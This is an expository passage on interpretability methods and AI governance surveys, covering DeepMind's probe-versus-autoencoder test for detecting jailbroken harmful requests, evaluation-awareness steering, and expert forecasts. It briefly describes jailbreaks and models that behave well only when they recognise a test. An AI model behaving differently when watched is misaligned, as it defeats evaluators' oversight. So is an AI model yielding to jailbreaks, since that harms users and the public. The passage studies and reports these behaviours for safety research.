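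Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested their own favourite method, sparse autoencoders. They reasoned that if the method was going to help with ambitious safety problems, it should already make something new possible. They chose the task of detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained on about 4,000 requests, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The hardest test used different datasets and jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

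An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information relevant to harmful intent.

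The result may be weaker evidence about autoencoders than it first appears. The team expected a detector built on a few clear concepts to work better on unfamiliar data than one that could draw on everything. That expectation could be wrong even if the autoencoder had found exactly the right concepts. Smith and colleagues also note that the model may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept. They gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority partly because other groups had reported similarly disappointing results.

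The autoencoders did help them notice misleading formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as requests that ended in brackets. The survey's argument is about this kind of unlisted flaw. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on such problems with simple methods. The two teams share members, so their findings are not fully independent.

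The DeepMind result partly supports inner interpretability. A linear probe reads a network's latent representations, so it counts as an inner method under the survey's definition, and here it gave engineers a way to monitor a model using little compute. But someone has to supply labelled examples of the problem first. The result therefore supports using inner methods to look for known dangers, but gives little support to the claim that people can use them to find dangers nobody has listed.

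Simple methods have also proved useful on frontier models. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic investigated evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass and still be unsafe. Researchers can use steering to suppress the model's internal signal for "this is a test" and see whether its behaviour changes. Nanda (2025) points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better in this investigation than more complex methods. Nanda leads the DeepMind team, which now prefers problems where it can measure success with today's models.

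Steering needs the same scepticism as any other tool, because it can create the behaviour it seems to reveal. In AuditBench, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have. The auditing agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

### The case for exploratory science

Researchers can reply that it is too early to judge the field by any of these tests. Scientists often spend a long time describing things before anyone can build with the knowledge. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare interpretability to a natural science, in which researchers observe networks, make conjectures and try to refute them. On this view, a careful study of a toy model can be worthwhile even if no engineer ever uses it. Räuker and colleagues agree that exploratory work has value.

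A strict demand for immediate usefulness might have ended research on linear probes early. The survey cites work from 2016 that used them to study what the intermediate layers of image classifiers represent. Nine years later, Smith and colleagues found that linear probes could detect harmful requests almost perfectly.

But the reply answers only part of the criticism. It is a good defence of toy models and expert labour, which are normal in a young science. Cherry-picking and untested explanations are still faults, in exploratory science as much as in engineering. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves require explanations to be falsifiable. They also require them to be faithful, meaning that an explanation must match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, because it can predict what a network does and still be wrong about how.

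The remaining disagreement is about how long to wait for a method to prove useful. Smith and colleagues think a method with a great future should already show some advantage, while a defender of exploration can say that the right task has not been found yet. That defence weakens each time a method loses a fair comparison to a simpler one, and sparse autoencoders have now lost several. It is still reasonable to fund some work on them, especially on why they fail, but a company deciding whether a model is safe to release should not rely on them alone.

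## Max Räuker's expert survey on AI governance and his forum comments

Interpretability researchers can test a tool by planting a flaw in a neural network and checking whether the tool finds it. People who work on AI governance have no comparable test, and in the early 2020s they disagreed about which goals would make AI safer. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, described what this meant for the foundation, which had struggled since about 2015 to find enough projects worth funding.

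Part of the trouble was a shortage of qualified longtermists. Muehlhauser estimated that a few thousand people worldwide were mainly longtermists, and few of them had the skills for governance work. Open Philanthropy therefore mostly funded people outside longtermism, but it often didn't know which goals they should pursue.

Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field and found "very little consensus" on which would do more good than harm. They even disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. That disagreement affects many other goals. For example, whether someone expects a rule that delays new models to help or do harm depends on whether they think slower progress is safer.

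Muehlhauser was one of several people who had tried to settle such questions through research, and he wasn't sure they had got much further. He thought it very hard to produce work that was correct, convincing to others and thorough enough to act on. He did not think experts had to agree before Open Philanthropy could spend heavily on a goal, but he took their disagreement as a sign that the underlying questions were difficult.

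### The questionnaire

Open Philanthropy commissioned Rethink Priorities to find out what people in the field thought. Michael Aird and Max Räuker (2023), in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, describe the result. In October and November 2022 the team wrote to 229 people and received 107 replies, a response rate of 47%. It asked each person about five things:

- their theory of victory, meaning the high-level plan they would propose for managing transformative AI with lasting good results
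- how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals
- which other intermediate goals they would suggest
- how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was
- when they expected transformative AI, which is AI with an effect on society comparable to that of the industrial revolution

The questionnaire defined an intermediate goal as more specific than an aim like "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. Aird and Max Räuker gave an example from global health, developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. That goal is narrower than saving lives and broader than paying for one vaccine trial. In AI governance, an intermediate goal might be to have outside experts test new models before release, and an intervention might be a campaign for one bill.

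This is a sensible level of detail for a survey. Almost everyone would agree with reducing AI risk, so a funder would learn nothing from their answers, while opinions about a particular bill go out of date when parliament votes on it. The wording of the funding question also affects what the answers mean. A respondent could consider a goal very important but have little enthusiasm for funding it, because it already has enough money or needs something other than money.

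### Access to the results

Aird and Max Räuker's announcement explains the survey's design but leaves out its results, including the ranking of the 53 goals and the respondents' estimates of existential risk and of when transformative AI would arrive. Those who wanted a summary had to request access to an online folder and follow a policy on sharing its contents. One reader asked why the findings weren't in the post, and another replied that the reasons were in the report.

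In July 2023, Aird let anyone with the link view the folder. He said his view of the risks and benefits had changed, and the folder had apparently reached the limit on how many people it could be shared with individually. He had approved every request until then, so the restriction had mostly just delayed people. The sharing policy still applied. Rethink Priorities still tells visitors to its website to request access, which may put off readers who don't know about the change.

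The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, made the full results of a similar survey public. *New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports overwhelming support among 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society for many safety practices, including risk assessments before release and audits by outsiders. This doesn't contradict Muehlhauser, because it is easier to agree that a company should assess a model's risks than to agree on whether the company building models more slowly would make the world safer.

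### What 107 replies can show

A response rate of 47% is respectable for busy specialists, but the respondents' views may still differ from those of everyone invited. Suppose 75 of the 107 respondents, or 70%, favoured funding some goal. If none of the 122 people who did not reply agreed with them, support among everyone invited would be 33%. If all of them agreed, it would be 86%. The true figure would probably be closer to 70% than to either extreme, unless people with certain views were less likely to answer. For instance, people in government or at AI companies may be more reluctant to put their opinions in writing.

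The 107 replies are also not independent. In a field this small, many respondents will have worked together or learned from the same few writers, so one influential person's error can appear in dozens of answers.

An average rating can hide disagreement among experts. If half the respondents rate a goal +2 (very useful) and half rate it −2 (very harmful), the average is 0, the same as for a goal that everyone considers pointless. A funder can ignore the pointless goal but should find out why experts disagree so strongly about the other one. The survey could show where such disagreements lie, which would already be useful given the problem Muehlhauser described, but not which side was right. To learn whether a goal would reduce risk, researchers need evidence about its effects, for example from similar rules in other industries.

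### Reasoning back from the end

John Wentworth, who posts on the forum LessWrong as johnswentworth, thinks surveys are the wrong way to choose goals. He said so in a discussion under his post *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance* (2023), without naming Rethink Priorities. He would start from the desired end, such as humanity surviving AI, and work backwards to what has to happen first. He would then have people criticize the resulting ideas and gather information on the available options. The main aim would be to find goals and obstacles that nobody had thought of, and a list of 53 known goals is poorly suited to that.

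In his own post, Wentworth says he wants AI companies to withhold dangerous models even when releasing them would be profitable. He expects that a company whose safety tests raise an alarm will hold some meetings, adjust the model until the alarm stops, and release it anyway. The company therefore needs an internal process with the power to stop a release, and he thinks companies build such processes after losing expensive lawsuits. His proposed goal is to make AI companies legally liable for the harm their products cause.

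Other users disputed the conclusion at once. One compared it to suing Adobe because teenagers use Photoshop to forge driving licences. Another argued that the manufacturer should pay when a faulty car battery kills someone, but not when a drunk driver does. Wentworth replied that if AI does far more good than harm, its makers can pay the damages and still earn plenty. Not all the critics accepted this, and one expected real courts to fall well short of that ideal.

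Reasoning backwards has a clear advantage because critics could attack each step, whereas a rating gives them only a number. But it did not produce agreement, and Wentworth could not have known from his own reasoning how many informed people would object, while a survey can find that out. The two methods also overlap more than he suggests, because Aird and Max Räuker asked for theories of victory (plans for reaching a desired end) and invited respondents to add their own goals.

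Wentworth accepts that surveys can create common knowledge, where people know what others think and know that the others know it too. This helps anyone deciding whether to back a goal publicly. Sharing results in a restricted folder is a poor way to create common knowledge, because readers cannot freely quote the results or assume that others have seen them.

### Uses since 2023

Aird and Max Räuker hoped the results would lead people to consider more options and help them decide how much attention each one deserves. There is some evidence that the survey has led people to consider more options. Under Rethink Priorities' announcement on LessWrong, a reader new to the field called the list of goals and responses valuable and was struck by how much there was to work on. A member of the survey team, whose name is missing from the copy of the thread, replied that two training programmes had put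 the report on their reading lists.

Within about a month, Muehlhauser had linked to Rethink Priorities' announcement in a post with twelve tentative ideas for US AI policy. Several AI policy reading lists and a proposal for a project on intermediate goals in nuclear risk also linked to the announcement. These links show that people found the survey useful as a reference, but not that anyone allocated money differently because of it.

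The same team member conceded that the survey had aged quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, just after the survey closed. The team member wrote that this and later events had "majorly changed the landscape", partly by creating opportunities to influence policy, and that readers might notice odd omissions. The list of goals has probably aged better than the ratings, because a goal can remain possible for years, while the case for funding it depends on political interest and on who else is already funding it.

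### Expert opinion in 2026

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about what AI and its governance will look like in 2035. Brandt and Segal (2026) report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that more than 80% of the experts expected governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected domestic institutions such as courts and regulators to keep up with AI. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. The experts saw an agreement between the United States and China as the most likely route to binding rules.

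The two surveys do not measure how opinion has changed since 2022, because the Council asked a different group of people and had them predict events rather than say what deserves funding. An expert who predicts fragmented governance may want to spend more on international agreements because they are missing, or less because they seem hopeless.

The experts' sharpest disagreement bears more directly on the choice of goals. 46% said a few actors will be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54% said dozens of states and other groups will. Brandt and Segal think this is probably because the experts disagree about whether progress will keep requiring huge amounts of computing power. If it does, governments can concentrate on a handful of companies. If small groups can build such systems cheaply, rules for those companies won't cover many developers, and preparing society for misuse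 becomes more important. The future cost of advanced AI is therefore a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's conclusion.

### Max Räuker on expert forecasts

Most of Max Räuker's forum writing on AI is in comments. His Effective Altruism Forum profile lists 548 comments, many of them short, informal replies, so they are better evidence of how he thinks than of his settled positions.

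In November 2025, Max Räuker commented on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which presented the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of more than 300 experts who regularly forecast AI's progress and effects. He liked the panel's written explanations and encouraged the institute to look for cruxes more than for numerical estimates. He doubted that experts are calibrated well enough (a calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time) for their forecasts of AI timelines to be very informative.

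The institute's representative answered that cruxes and numbers are closely related, because a good crux is a question whose answer would change a forecast. For example, an expert might put the chance of some disaster at 40% if advanced AI becomes cheap and at 5% if it stays expensive. The 35-point difference measures how much the forecast depends on cost. Max Räuker largely agreed, and added that experts have to be concrete when they give numbers. But he thought experts often have insights that no prepared question covers, and suggested an optional box at the end for anything else they consider important.

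One reason to want the panel's explanations as well as its numbers is that the experts disagreed widely, and the numbers alone don't show why. The experts were asked what share of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered by AI. The median answer was 25%, but the most optimistic quarter said at least 50% and the least optimistic quarter said 10% or less.

Even the people who collect a number can also misread it. The institute asked experts what share of the panel would say, in December 2030, that events had most closely matched the rapid scenario. It first reported their answer as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose a scenario will answer 30% whether they are barely confident in that prediction or almost certain of it. Readers pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected its wording.

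Max Räuker's experience as a forecaster may have influenced these views. In one tournament, an early forecast on pandemics took him about 90 minutes. Feedback from teammates often arrived more than a week later, when he had forgotten most of his reasoning, and many of their notes seemed hastily written. He thought teams of three to five people and questions matched to each expert's knowledge would have worked better. If other experts find writing down their reasons as laborious as he did, surveys that ask for cruxes will have to be short.

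He also asked the institute for forecasts that depend on whether a particular measure is taken, which would address Muehlhauser's problem more directly than ratings do. Forecasters would estimate the probability of a disaster with and without the measure, and the difference would suggest how much the measure helps. But the difference can mislead if, for example, governments sign a treaty only after a serious accident, as many of the Council's experts might expect. Worlds with a treaty would then tend to be more dangerous, and the treaty could look harmful even if it helps.

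The institute has since done part of this. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it surveyed the panel in May and June 2026, and both experts and forecasters with strong records thought AI was more likely than not to cause a major harmful event by 2050. For many questions, it asked them to assume a particular pace of AI progress, which helps distinguish the risks of rapid progress from other risks. The institute also repeats questions, which can show whether respondents have changed their minds, as a one-time survey like the one from 2022 can't. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked the panel again about AI's effect on society by 2040, a question it had first asked in 2025.

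### International races and public opinion

Max Räuker worries about coordination failures but does not think a race between states is inevitable. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in an interview that falling behind would threaten a country's existence if its rival were racing, and that leaders who miss this will learn it from their own superintelligent AI systems. Räuker replied that some leaders already say AI is vitally important but do not act accordingly. He thought advisers in China and the United States had probably been telling their leaders the same thing, and he saw no clear reason why a president would trust an AI much more than personal advisers. He also suspected that a superintelligent system would recommend cooperation, or at most limited racing.

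His point about leaders is stronger than his point about what the AI would recommend, for which he gave no evidence. Kokotajlo's argument also depends less on trust in AI than it may seem to, because a government that could see a rival's factories filling with robots might start racing without any advice.

Räuker thinks ideas can spread quickly among the public. When another user noted that some ideas take decades to win acceptance, Räuker pointed to bias in machine learning, which he thought had become a consensus concern among researchers and policy specialists in about five years (*All of MaxRa's Comments + Replies*). The other user answered that universities and technology companies were already inclined to fight bias, an advantage that other risks from AI might not have.

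He nevertheless called it "extremely unlikely" that a moral backlash could make AI researchers outcasts whom nobody would befriend, marry or rent a home to, even if its supporters devoted all their resources to it. Another user had proposed such a backlash as a way to slow AI down. Räuker argued that AI covers too many different things, so people would blame the makers of a harmful product and not the whole field. He added that many developers would seem reasonable and would condemn the worst uses themselves, and that many applications would bring obvious benefits.

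But he did expect public worry to grow, even if progress was slow and mostly harmless. He thought that as people used AI in more parts of life, it would be involved in more harmful events, and he gave the example of a chatbot that had apparently contributed to a suicide. AI would also keep feeling strange and new, which would lead more serious people to study the risks and make the concerns more credible. Growing worry doesn't have to turn into a moral backlash, because people can want AI to slow down without thinking badly of those who build it.
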